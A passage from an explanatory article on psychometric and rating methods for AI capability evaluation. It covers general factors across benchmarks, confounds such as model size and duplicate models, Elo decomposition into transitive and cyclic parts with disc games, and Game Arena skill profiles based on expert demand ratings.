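An analyst can check for shared growth by removing the trend over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did this for its five benchmarks, where release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each. Removing a linear trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Shared growth therefore seems to inflate the general factor without fully explaining it.

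In the same paper, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among models from April to September 2024. The paper attributes the fall to developers specializing. But the first period is about twice as long, which gave scores more time to rise together, and each figure is based on only seven models.

Skills can also rise together because developers work to improve all of them. In its analysis of "Claudiness", Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, where each ability needs separate work but customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. One possible test is a benchmark of something unusual that developers haven't trained their models to do. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favor the deep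 world. This test is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contained.

### Adjusting for model size

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so size, like release date, can produce correlations between them. Kearns studied this with 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks such as recognizing sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers), then subtracted the prediction from the score. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

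Most of the correlation therefore remains. An average correlation of 0.48 across 19 subtasks still implies that the first component explains at least half the variance. Some of this remaining correlation may reflect other kinds of scale, since models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

Kearns also proposed a factor model that includes size directly, the structured capabilities model:

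capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

Each of the five capabilities has its own w. To transform a score B, Kearns takes the logarithm of (B − c)/(1 − B), where c is the score expected from guessing, and then rescales the result for each subtask. On questions with two options, c is 0.5, so a score of 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes log(0.25/0.25), or 0, before rescaling.

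In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version with transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have removed the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. These factors can also correlate, so a general ability could still lie behind them.

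The evidence on fit is mixed. Including size improved two criteria that penalize extra parameters but slightly worsened the usual measures of absolute fit.

Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict scores on a new task by hiding one subtask at a time and estimating the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between the capabilities and scores on the hidden subtask, then used that relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%.

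| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Structured capabilities beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a single subtask produced about 70% of the gap between their averages. This is only weak evidence that adjusting for size improves predictions. Both methods beat size alone on every subtask, which is good evidence that scores on other tasks contain information that size does not.

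### Tests that draw on the same elements

The psychologist Charles Spearman explained the positive correlations between people's test scores by a single general factor, which he called g. From 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that such correlations could arise without one. If each test draws on a random 50 of 100 independent elements, such as facts, habits and small procedures, any two tests will have about 25 elements in common. That is half of each test's elements, so the scores will correlate at about 0.5. With 12 such tests, the first principal component would explain about 54% of the variance, although there is probably no element that all 12 tests use.

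If one test draws on a proportion p₁ of the elements and another on p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). A single factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ gives exactly the same figure, so correlations alone can't distinguish the two accounts. (Thomson fixed the number of elements in each test. As *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes, including each element independently with a fixed probability comes to much the same thing when there are many.)

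Thomson's account is plausible for agents, because many benchmarks require the same small skills, such as following instructions and producing valid output. But Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to avoid, because an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and a large stock of such elements is a general ability.

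Critics also raise empirical objections. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017), they claim that some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated ones correlate highly. The paper adds that these findings may not be robust.

### Skills that help one another grow

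Better language can help a child to reason, and better reasoning can help the child to learn language. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and describe it with a model from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps skill i. With two skills that help each other equally, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. If M is 0.5 and the limits are 10 and 4, the skills end at 16 and 12.

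If the two limits are uncorrelated across agents and vary equally, the final skills correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.8 when M is 0.5 and 0.38 when M is 0.2. If every skill helps every other equally, the correlations have the same pattern as those produced by a single factor with equal loadings.

Distinguishing mutualism from a general factor requires data on how abilities change over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model accounted for these changes better than a general-factor model did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result with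 227 children aged 6 to 8.

Researchers could do something similar with a language model by testing it at many points during training. If mutualism is at work, a version that is unusually good at planning should later improve faster at using tools.

### Copies counted as separate models

Factor analysis treats every model as a separate observation, but many public models are modified copies of others. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Developers had trained only six from scratch, and the rest were modified versions of those six.

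Copies of a single model on a leaderboard can create a general factor or hide one. If two skills are unrelated among the other models, and copies of one weak model make up half of the leaderboard, the skills will correlate at 0.67 when that model is two standard deviations below the other models' average on both. If it is two standard deviations below average on one skill and two above on the other, they will correlate at −0.67. Copies also make results look more precise than they are, because the leaderboard has many more rows than independent models.

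Ilić and Gignac tried to remove copies by reducing 3,862 models to samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591, and found very similar results in all three. This makes it less likely that near-identical uploads produced their general factor. But for the smallest sample they identified copies by similar names and equal numbers of parameters, so two versions of the same model with dissimilar names could both have remained in the sample.

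### Factors that reflect difficulty

Unequal difficulty can have the opposite effect and make a single skill look like several. Suppose each agent passes every item below its ability and fails every item above it. If 90% of agents pass the easy items and 10% pass the hard ones, two easy items correlate at 1, but an easy item and a hard item correlate at only 0.11. With three items of each kind, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.33 and 2.67, so Kaiser's rule would keep two components even though one ability determines all six results. Item response models largely avoid this mistake because they estimate each item's difficulty.

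Benchmark scores have the same problem near their upper and lower limits. Suppose ten agents have abilities from 1 to 10. An easy benchmark gives each agent a score equal to its ability, up to a maximum of 5, so the five strongest agents all get the same score. A hard benchmark gives 0 for abilities up to 5 and one point for each step above that. Both scores depend only on ability, yet their correlation is just 0.59.

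Kearns's factors may partly reflect task difficulty. The first loads on tasks such as counting objects and starts to rise among fairly small models. The second starts to rise among larger models and loads on tasks such as spotting sarcasm. The third is mostly present in the largest models and loads on tracking shuffled objects. Kearns interprets them as separate capabilities, but a single ability could produce much the same sequence on easy, medium and hard tasks. The transformation of the scores reduces this risk but can't reveal differences between models that are all guessing.

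### Apparent trade-offs between equally strong agents

If scores for tactics and communication add up to 10 for every agent in a comparison, an agent that scores 7 on tactics must score 3 on communication. The two scores then correlate at −1, however the skills are related among agents in general.

The agents don't have to be exactly equal for this to happen. Suppose two skills vary equally and correlate at 0.5 in the full population. If an analyst selects agents so that the standard deviation of overall strength falls to a third of its original value, while the difference between the two skills varies as before, the correlation in the selected group is −0.5. An analyst who studies only the top of a leaderboard can therefore find a trade-off even when the whole leaderboard shows a general factor.

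Subtracting a general factor has a similar effect. If an analyst subtracts each model's average from its scores on five benchmarks, the five remainders must add up to zero. When they vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the first component, which had nearly equal weights, from its five benchmarks and found an average correlation of −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce almost exactly this correlation, from which the paper concludes that, once the general factor is removed, gains in one capability come at the expense of another.

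Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53, while arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. This pattern could reflect a real second dimension, although it did not pass the paper's parallel analysis. But it isn't good evidence of a trade-off, because with only the trend over time removed, arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at 0.47. A model that was good at one for its release date tended to be good at the other too.

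### What a general factor is good for

A general factor can be useful for prediction whatever produced it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the table filled in. Two dimensions were enough to predict hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that g, the general factor in human intelligence, predicts academic achievement, job performance, income and health.

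If more parameters and more training improve almost everything a model does, their shared effect may be its general ability, and adjusting for size would remove part of that ability. Similarly, people who exercise more tend to be better at both running and swimming. Adjusting for exercise would weaken the correlation between the two, but it wouldn't show that physical fitness isn't real.

Model size probably explains only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so most of the differences between models have other causes. They also note that their tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people. One likely reason is that long tests contain less random error, since the average was 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The tests were also fairly similar, and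 none covered spatial ability, so a broader set might have produced a weaker general factor.

### Differences between models and the parts of one model

Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, which may have little to do with how any one model works. Similarly, Van der Maas and colleagues argue that a single factor in people's test scores doesn't imply that the brain contains a single module for general intelligence. But according to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, the theory of general intelligence does interpret the general factor, g, as an ability within each person.

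Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate two ways to interpret a factor. Thermometers in different places have a common factor because temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarizes many figures but doesn't cause any of them.

Two separate modules can vary together closely enough to produce a single factor, as the lengths of people's left and right legs do. Conversely, agents that all rely on one mechanism could show several factors if their developers trained them on different mixtures of tasks.

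A skill that is equally strong in every agent won't appear in any factor, however important it is. If all the agents on a leaderboard read English perfectly, reading contributes nothing to the correlations between their scores, even though an agent that couldn't read English would fail almost every task.

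## Splitting Elo ratings into transitive and cyclic parts

Factor analysis uses scores on separate benchmarks, but matches between agents also show who beat whom. An Elo rating discards much of this information. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) recovers it by splitting a table of match results into a transitive part, which ratings explain, and a cyclic part, like rock-paper-scissors, which they can't.

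### Ratings and what they leave over

Suppose A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 60%. The method first converts each win rate to a logit. A's logit against B is 1.39, so B's logit against A is −1.39. A table of these logits is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two agents reverses the sign.

An agent's rating, r, is the average of its logits, counting 0 for a match against itself. A gets (0 + 1.39 − 0.41)/3, or 0.33, while B gets −0.18 and C gets −0.15. The differences between ratings make up the transitive part of the table. Subtracting them from the logits leaves the cyclic part:

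| Match | Win rate | Logit | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B against C | 70% | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| C against A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

With three agents, the cyclic part is the same at each step around the loop. With more agents it varies, but each agent's cyclic parts still add up to zero, so the cyclic part gives no agent an overall advantage. The ratings alone predict a 62% chance that A beats C, but A loses 60% of those games.

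(Ordinary Elo ratings differ slightly from these averages when there is a cyclic part, because they depend on total wins. If every pair played equally often, B and C would have the same Elo rating, since each wins 45% of its games.)

Elo predicts every win probability correctly only if the cyclic part is zero. This happens when the logits around every trio of agents cancel out:

logit P(i beats j) + logit P(j beats k) + logit P(k beats i) = 0

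*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) expresses the same condition in terms of bets. In the example, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.336. The chance of the three opposite results is 0.024. If Elo were right, the two loops would be equally likely, and nobody could expect to profit by betting on one against the other.

A table can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. In one of their examples, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C only 51% of the time. The ranking A, B, C gives the right favorite in every pairing, but the cyclic part is about 3 logits per match because C does far better against A than expected from the other two results. If instead A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each 51% of the time, the table would contain a cycle, but its cyclic part would be only 0.04 logits per match.

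### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues describe the cyclic part with a few extra numbers per agent. Their model, multidimensional Elo or mElo, is:

logit P(i beats j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + cᵢᵀΩcⱼ

Here cᵢ is a list of style coordinates for agent i, and Ω is a fixed table of 0s, 1s and −1s that determines how two agents' coordinates combine. With two coordinates, (x, y), the last term is xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ, which equals the product of the lengths of cᵢ and cⱼ and the sine of the angle from cᵢ to cⱼ. Longer lists add more terms of the same kind.

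Take a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each option beats the next 70% of the time. Every option wins half its games overall, so all three Elo ratings are equal and Elo predicts 50% for every match. To recover the real win rates, mElo needs a last term of 0.847, the logit of 70%. Three vectors 120 degrees apart will produce it. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so their squared length has to be 0.847/0.866, or about 0.98:

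| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.989 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.495 | 0.857 |
| Paper | −0.495 | −0.857 |

For rock against scissors, the term is 0.989 × 0.857 − 0 × (−0.495), which equals 0.85 and gives rock its 70% win rate. Scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same value.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the two-coordinate version on eight Go programs, consisting of seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Three of them formed a cycle:

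| Match | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings favored the wrong program in two of the three matches, while mElo ratings favored the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, the reported errors work out to a typical 11 percentage points per match for Elo and 5 for mElo. These figures measure how well each model fits existing results, not how well it predicts new ones. mElo uses three numbers for each of the eight programs to fit only 28 pairings, so its better fit is not surprising.

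### Why additive skills collapse into one rating

It is tempting to read the style coordinates as component skills, such as tactics and communication. But skills that add up in the logit don't appear in them at all. Suppose that both skills help an agent win:

logit P(i beats j) = a(tacticsᵢ − tacticsⱼ) + b(communicationᵢ − communicationⱼ)

Collecting each agent's terms turns the right-hand side into rᵢ − rⱼ, where r = a × tactics + b × communication is an ordinary Elo rating. If a and b are both 1, a tactician with skills (2, 0) and a communicator with skills (0, 2) both have a rating of 2. Every opponent has the same chance of beating either one, so it is impossible to tell them apart from their results, however many games they play.

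Balduzzi and colleagues say this is why the obvious extension of Elo, a list of skills with fixed weights, fails. The problem is the same for 20 skills as for two. It also arises when skills combine in more complicated ways, such as when an agent's rating equals the lower of its two skills, as long as the result depends only on the difference between the two agents' ratings. Match results from a single game therefore can't reveal such skills, but results from other games, which weight the skills differently, might.

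The cyclic part instead describes how styles counter each other. For example, a poker player who bluffs a lot does well against opponents who rarely call and badly against those who often do. Measure both habits relative to the average player, and suppose that:

logit P(i beats j) = callingᵢ × bluffingⱼ − bluffingᵢ × callingⱼ

An agent with a bluffing score of 1 and a calling score of 0 wins 73% of games against an opponent with a bluffing score of 0 and a calling score of −1, but only 27% if the opponent's calling score is 1. It wins half its games against average opponents. Neither bluffing nor calling is therefore a skill where more is always better. Making this agent bluff more would improve its results against some opponents and worsen them against others.

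### Disc games

An mElo term, xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ, can also model a whole game by itself. This model is called a disc game, and each player in it is a point (x, y) on a plane. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) proved that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. It is cyclic if the points surround the origin, as rock, paper and scissors do above, and transitive if they all lie on one side of some line through the origin. Elo is the special case in which every player's y is 1, so the term becomes xᵢ − xⱼ.

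For a transitive disc game, Bertrand and colleagues choose coordinates in which every y is positive and rewrite the logit as:

yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ/yᵢ − xⱼ/yⱼ)

They interpret x/y as a player's strength, or skill, and y as its consistency. The stronger player is the favorite, and it wins more often when both players are more consistent. If one player is stronger by 1, it wins 73% of the time when both consistencies are 1, 98% when both are 2, and 56% when both are 0.5. Higher consistency makes a player more likely to beat weaker opponents but also more likely to lose to stronger ones. This differs from reliability, since an agent that sometimes runs out of time will lose more games to weak opponents but won't win more against strong ones.

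The second score can correct Elo's ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats each of the other two players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. In a balanced schedule, player 2 wins 70% of its games and player 1 wins 55%, so Elo ranks player 2 first, although player 1 is favored against both opponents. A disc game fits all three results exactly. It gives player 1 the highest strength and a consistency less than a tenth of player 2's.

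But the scores themselves are partly a matter of convention. These two descriptions give the same prediction for every match:

| | Strength, consistency | Strength, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 1 | 0.67, 1.5 |
| Player 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Player 3 | −1, 1 | −2, 0.5 |

The players are equally consistent on the left, while player 1 is three times as consistent as player 3 on the right. The logit for player 1 against player 3 is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 on the left and 1.5 × 0.5 × 2.67 = 2 on the right.

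Liu, Chen and Yan proved in *Close and Sort* (2026) that match results determine the points of a disc game only up to area-preserving rotations, stretches and shears. Bertrand and colleagues require the two coordinates to be at right angles, which rules out the right-hand description but still allows some rotations. The axes therefore have no meaning of their own, as with factors, and bluffing and calling are only one possible pair for the poker example.

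### Whether to remove an Elo part first

mElo subtracts the ratings before finding disc games. Bertrand and colleagues instead break the whole table of logits into disc games, starting with the largest, and prove that at most one of them is transitive. If the largest is transitive, it provides the ranking. With one disc game, their method needs two numbers per agent, while mElo needs three.

They tested both methods by hiding 20% of the entries in a table and predicting them from the rest. For an artificial game that was half Elo and half cyclic, the typical error was 19 percentage points with Elo, 18 with one disc game and 5 with two. On tables from real games, their method predicted better than mElo on average and used fewer numbers.

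However, the comparison with mElo may be unfair. The artificial tables consist of an Elo part and one disc game, so mElo should have fitted them almost perfectly. But its typical error on the half-and-half table was 19 points, and it did far worse than Elo even on a pure Elo table. The errors listed for mElo also match those of a different method exactly in every column, which suggests a problem with the implementation.

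Neither method always gets the order of the players right. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) construct a transitive game that splits into two cyclic disc games and no transitive one. They also show that the transitive part of mElo can reverse who beats whom. These errors occur because both methods fit the size of each advantage, so one large win can outweigh several narrow ones.

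To fix this, they compress the table before computing Elo ratings, so that a 55% win counts nearly as much as a 95% win. In the earlier example, player 1 then comes first because it beats two opponents and player 2 beats only one. This version is more useful to a developer who wants to identify the favorite in each match, while the ordinary split is more useful for measuring how much of the results one rating can explain.

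### Ratings depend on who plays whom

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that even when the table has a cyclic part, there is exactly one set of ordinary Elo ratings at which the expected change is zero, provided that the matches connect all the players. But whenever the cyclic part isn't zero, at least two schedules lead to different ratings.

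In the rock-paper-scissors game with 70% wins, suppose that rock plays only scissors, and scissors plays both rock and paper. Rock's rating will be 147 Elo points above scissors', which will be 147 points above paper's. Elo then gives rock an 84% chance of beating paper, although paper would win 70% of those games. More matches between the same pairs wouldn't correct the error. Platforms that mostly pair agents with similar ratings can produce a milder version of this problem.

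Balduzzi and colleagues point out that copies of an agent have a similar effect. If a second copy of scissors joins the game and everyone plays everyone equally often, rock gets the highest rating because it now has two opponents it usually beats. A developer could raise an agent's rating this way without improving it.

### Chance and sparse data

Random error produces apparent cycles. *The Network HHD* shows that, when n agents all play each other and the errors are independent, on average 2/n of the squared error goes into the transitive part and the rest into the cyclic part. With ten agents, 80% goes into the cyclic part. If ten equally good agents played 40 games per pair without draws, chance alone would produce a typical cyclic part of about 0.28 logits, which corresponds to a win rate of 57%. An analyst should therefore compare the observed cyclic part with simulated results in which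 Elo is exactly right, or check that it reappears in a separate set of games.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight of their datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena votes on language models' answers. The rejections don't prove that there were cycles, since players' skills also changed over time. The best of three systems with one main score per player (Elo and two close relatives) predicted each game from earlier ones better than mElo did on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where 27 competitors had played about 4,600 games each.

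Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success to the small number of games per player, which makes extra coordinates hard to estimate. The 7,000 tennis players, for example, averaged only 52 games each. Sparse data can't fully explain the Chatbot Arena result, because the 129 models there averaged about 23,000 comparisons each. Elo and the systems with extra coordinates did almost equally well on that dataset, perhaps because the cyclic part was small.

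*Close and Sort* analyzed related data in which language models judged other AI systems' answers. In samples of seven systems, the largest disc game accounted for 89.2% of the squared logits. But a table of seven systems has at most three disc games, and the largest may be mostly an ordinary ranking, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the judging was cyclic.

### Tying a style to a named trait

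Information about the agents themselves can help to interpret the axes. In what *The Network HHD* calls a trait-performance model, each competitor has a list of traits, and the logit for a match is a function of both competitors' traits. If the traits of different competitors are independent draws from the same population and everyone plays everyone, the expected size of the cyclic part, as a share of all the squared logits, is:

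(1 − 2ρ)(1 − 2/n)

Here ρ, which can range from 0 to 0.5, is the correlation between a competitor's logit against one random opponent and its logit against another. If skills simply add up, ρ is 0.5 and the cyclic part disappears, however many skills there are. In the bluffing example ρ is 0, because doing well against one opponent doesn't predict doing well against another. With ten players and a ρ of 0.4, the expected cyclic share is 16%. The formula predicts how much styles matter but doesn't identify them.

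Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, tried to identify them by comparing disc games with known traits. They analyzed battles between 735 Pokémon, the creatures in a video game series, using only the results. The largest disc game was transitive, and a creature's position in it closely followed its speed. In the next largest, the creatures formed clusters that matched their official types, with water beating fire, fire beating grass and grass beating water. The average advantages between types closely resembled the game's own attack table.

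This is good evidence that the disc game reflects type, because the attack table provides an independent check, though most agents have no such table.

In a small version of poker, the researchers could go further because they had generated the players and knew how often each would bet or call with every card. They fitted each player's position as a weighted sum of these probabilities and looked for directions that involved as few of the probabilities as possible. The two largest disc games, which made up 49% and 30% of the structure, both corresponded to trade-offs between bluffing and calling. However, searching for simple directions is a choice of rotation, much like varimax. All the players also played close to optimally, where a weighted sum is a good approximation. Agents that differ more may not have such simple axes.

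The number of disc games can also exceed the number of traits. In one version of Colonel Blotto, players divide their troops among three zones worth 1, 2 and 4 points, so whoever takes the most valuable zone wins. A single trait, determined almost entirely by the number of troops sent to that zone, decides every match. But the largest disc game captures only 90% of the structure, and the analysis adds a series of smaller, cyclic ones to account for the sudden change from losing to winning. These smaller games don't represent separate playing styles.

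Recent poker results for language models may show a real style effect. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 20,000 hands against each opponent. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Those two models also folded most often when an opponent raised at the start of a hand, 44% and 34% of the time, compared with 24% or less for the other models. GPT-5 mini raised this way at 98% of its opportunities, more than any other model.

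Frequent raising may work well against opponents who fold too much. But this explanation rests on two pairings, and the folding rates are averages over all opponents. Also, the ranking is based on chips and the head-to-head figures on matches, so a model that wins many matches narrowly and loses a few heavily can do well head-to-head but rank poorly. A more direct test would be to instruct Gemini 3 Pro to fold less often and replay its matches against GPT-5 mini.

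## Skill profiles built from expert ratings of games

To build a skill profile from expert ratings, people choose a list of skills and rate how much each game demands of each one before looking at the match results. The skills therefore have names from the start, whereas playing styles extracted from match results have to be named by an analyst afterward. An agent that does well mostly in games that demand a lot of planning gets a high planning score. Demand ratings are a graded version of a Q-matrix, so nobody has to choose a rotation, but the profile can be no better than the ratings and the selection of games.

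### How Game Arena builds a profile

Plomecka and colleagues applied this method to 147,015 matches between 39 models in the ten games on Game Arena. Fifteen AI researchers, none of whom wrote the paper, rated the games on six skills from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). Planning means looking ahead over many turns, and tactics means handling threats and forced moves that resolve within a turn or two. Spatial reasoning is reading the layout of the board, belief reasoning is inferring hidden information, and social reasoning is working out what other players want and expect. Language includes giving and interpreting clues.

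Chess got average ratings of 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language. Word Association, a team game of one-word clues, got 1.22 and 4.56.

The score of a model i on a skill d is:

score(i, d) = average over games g of m(i, g) × e(g, d)

Here e(g, d) is the game's average demand rating. The margin, m(i, g), is the model's predicted win probability in that game, averaged over opponents, minus 0.5. Suppose a model plays only chess, with a margin of +1 percentage point, and Word Association, with a margin of −1 percentage point. Its planning score is (4.93 − 1.22)/2, or 1.86, and its language score is (0.13 − 4.56)/2, or −2.22.

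Finally, Plomecka and colleagues rescale each skill so that the lowest of the 39 models gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A score of 1 therefore means the model is the best of these 39 at that skill, and scores run from 0 to 1 whether the models differ a little or a lot.

The margins are calculated from a separate set of ratings, which a penalty shrinks strongly towards zero. Depending on the game, the best and worst models are 0.6 to 9.9 Elo points apart in these ratings, compared with 317 to 1,648 in the ordinary leaderboards. No margin against a single opponent exceeds 1.5 percentage points, and margins this small are almost exactly proportional to rating differences. Plomecka and colleagues therefore describe the profile as "in effect a demand-weighted average of each model's centered ratings".

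The penalty keeps ratings so close to zero that each one is nearly proportional to the model's wins minus its losses, divided by the total number of matches in that game. The ratings therefore barely correct for the strength of opponents, and a model that wins 70% of 400 matches gets about twice the rating of one that wins 70% of 200. The order of the models still agrees well with the ordinary leaderboards (rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98), but the gaps between their ratings are less trustworthy.

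### Two models with similar ratings

The main illustration in the paper is Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall ratings were once almost equal. Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scores higher on belief reasoning, social reasoning and language. Their 378 direct matches show where the difference comes from:

| Game | Planning demand | Belief demand | Opus 5 won | Drawn | Sol won |
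|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 4.67 | 1.00 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Four in a Row | 4.50 | 0.21 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkers | 4.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark Hex | 4.25 | 3.25 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 0.25 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Coin Game | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 4.93 | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 4.14 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

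As the profiles suggest, Opus 5 does well in the games near the top of the table and Sol in those near the bottom. But Sol won all eight games of chess, which the raters thought demanded the most planning of any game. The full leaderboards show the same reversal, with Sol ranked 13th at chess and 27th at checkers, and Opus 5 ranked 26th at chess and 6th at checkers. If planning were one skill shared by both games, we would expect the better planner to be ahead in both. Something specific to chess, perhaps how much of the training data is about it, seems to matter more here than whatever the planning score measures.

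The poker result also has more than one explanation. In the hands that Plomecka and colleagues examined, Opus 5 bet or raised in 49.6% of its actions and Sol in 29.4%. Opus 5's losses count in the profile as evidence of weaker belief and social reasoning, but Opus 5 may simply bet too often against an opponent that calls.

The language comparison is the weakest, because Opus 5 has no Word Association results in the final data. Its language score comes from bargaining, poker and, very slightly, chess. Plomecka and colleagues also chose the pair for its near-equal ratings, which makes contrasting profiles likely. (The ratings have since moved apart, to 248 for Opus 5 and 222 for Sol.)

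### What ten games can tell apart

Across the ten games, the demand ratings for planning and tactics correlate at 0.92, as do those for belief and social reasoning. Spatial reasoning correlates at 0.90 with planning and 0.85 with tactics. Tactics and social reasoning correlate at −0.93. Apart from its only word game, the suite therefore contains little more than a contrast between open board games and games of hidden information or cooperation.

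A model that does well at chess gets credit for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning at once. If every model's margins in the ten games were independent random numbers with the same spread, no skill would carry over from one game to another. The models' planning and tactics scores would still correlate at 0.99, and their belief and social scores at 0.97, because the games have such similar weights for the two skills in each pair. High scores for both planning and tactics are therefore little more informative than a high score for either one.

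The language weight, by contrast, is concentrated in one game. Word Association holds 69% of it, bargaining 17% and poker 12%. For a model that played all ten games, the language score is therefore mostly a Word Association score, and nothing in the data can distinguish general language ability from skill at that game.

A skill profile averages over games, so it can hide a failure in one of them. Gemini 4 Carbon reaches the top of the scale on all six skills, yet it ranks last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a game the raters gave 4.00 for each of planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. Its interval there overlaps with those of several models just above it. Its planning score is still high because Dots and Boxes accounts for only 12% of the planning weight in the games it played, and it came first in chess, checkers, Four in a Row and Lines of Action. It also used 46,326 tokens per turn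 on Dots and Boxes, more than twice as many as any other model, so something other than poor planning may have gone wrong. Either way, a developer would want to know about the failure and couldn't learn of it from the profile. Gemini 4 Carbon also has the top score for belief reasoning, although it did not play poker, the game with the highest belief rating.

Adding games could fix some of this. A puzzle that requires long plans but contains no immediate threats would separate planning from tactics, and a second and third word game would make the language score depend less on one set of rules. The demand table helps find such gaps, which is one of the uses Plomecka and colleagues intended. They can also recompute every profile after changing the ratings, without playing more matches.

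### How far the raters agreed

Plomecka and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.745 overall and between 0.77 and 0.82 for Four in a Row, Lines of Action, chess, checkers and Dots and Boxes. It was lower for bargaining (0.70), Word Association (0.67) and poker (0.62), and much lower for the Coin Game (0.44), where teammates collect coins without communicating, and Dark Hex (0.34), a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones.

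Those last five games are also the only ones with a belief rating above 3. The belief scores, and to a large extent the social scores, therefore depend on the games the raters agreed about least. Raters skipped games they didn't know, which left only three raters each for the Coin Game and Lines of Action and four for Dark Hex. Some of the higher agreement may also come from easy judgments, such as that checkers doesn't require language.

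The paper describes the profiles as relative summaries based on expert judgement, not absolute measurements of capability. It recommends repeating the ratings and adding more games with hidden information, several parties or mixed motives.

### Rating questions instead of games

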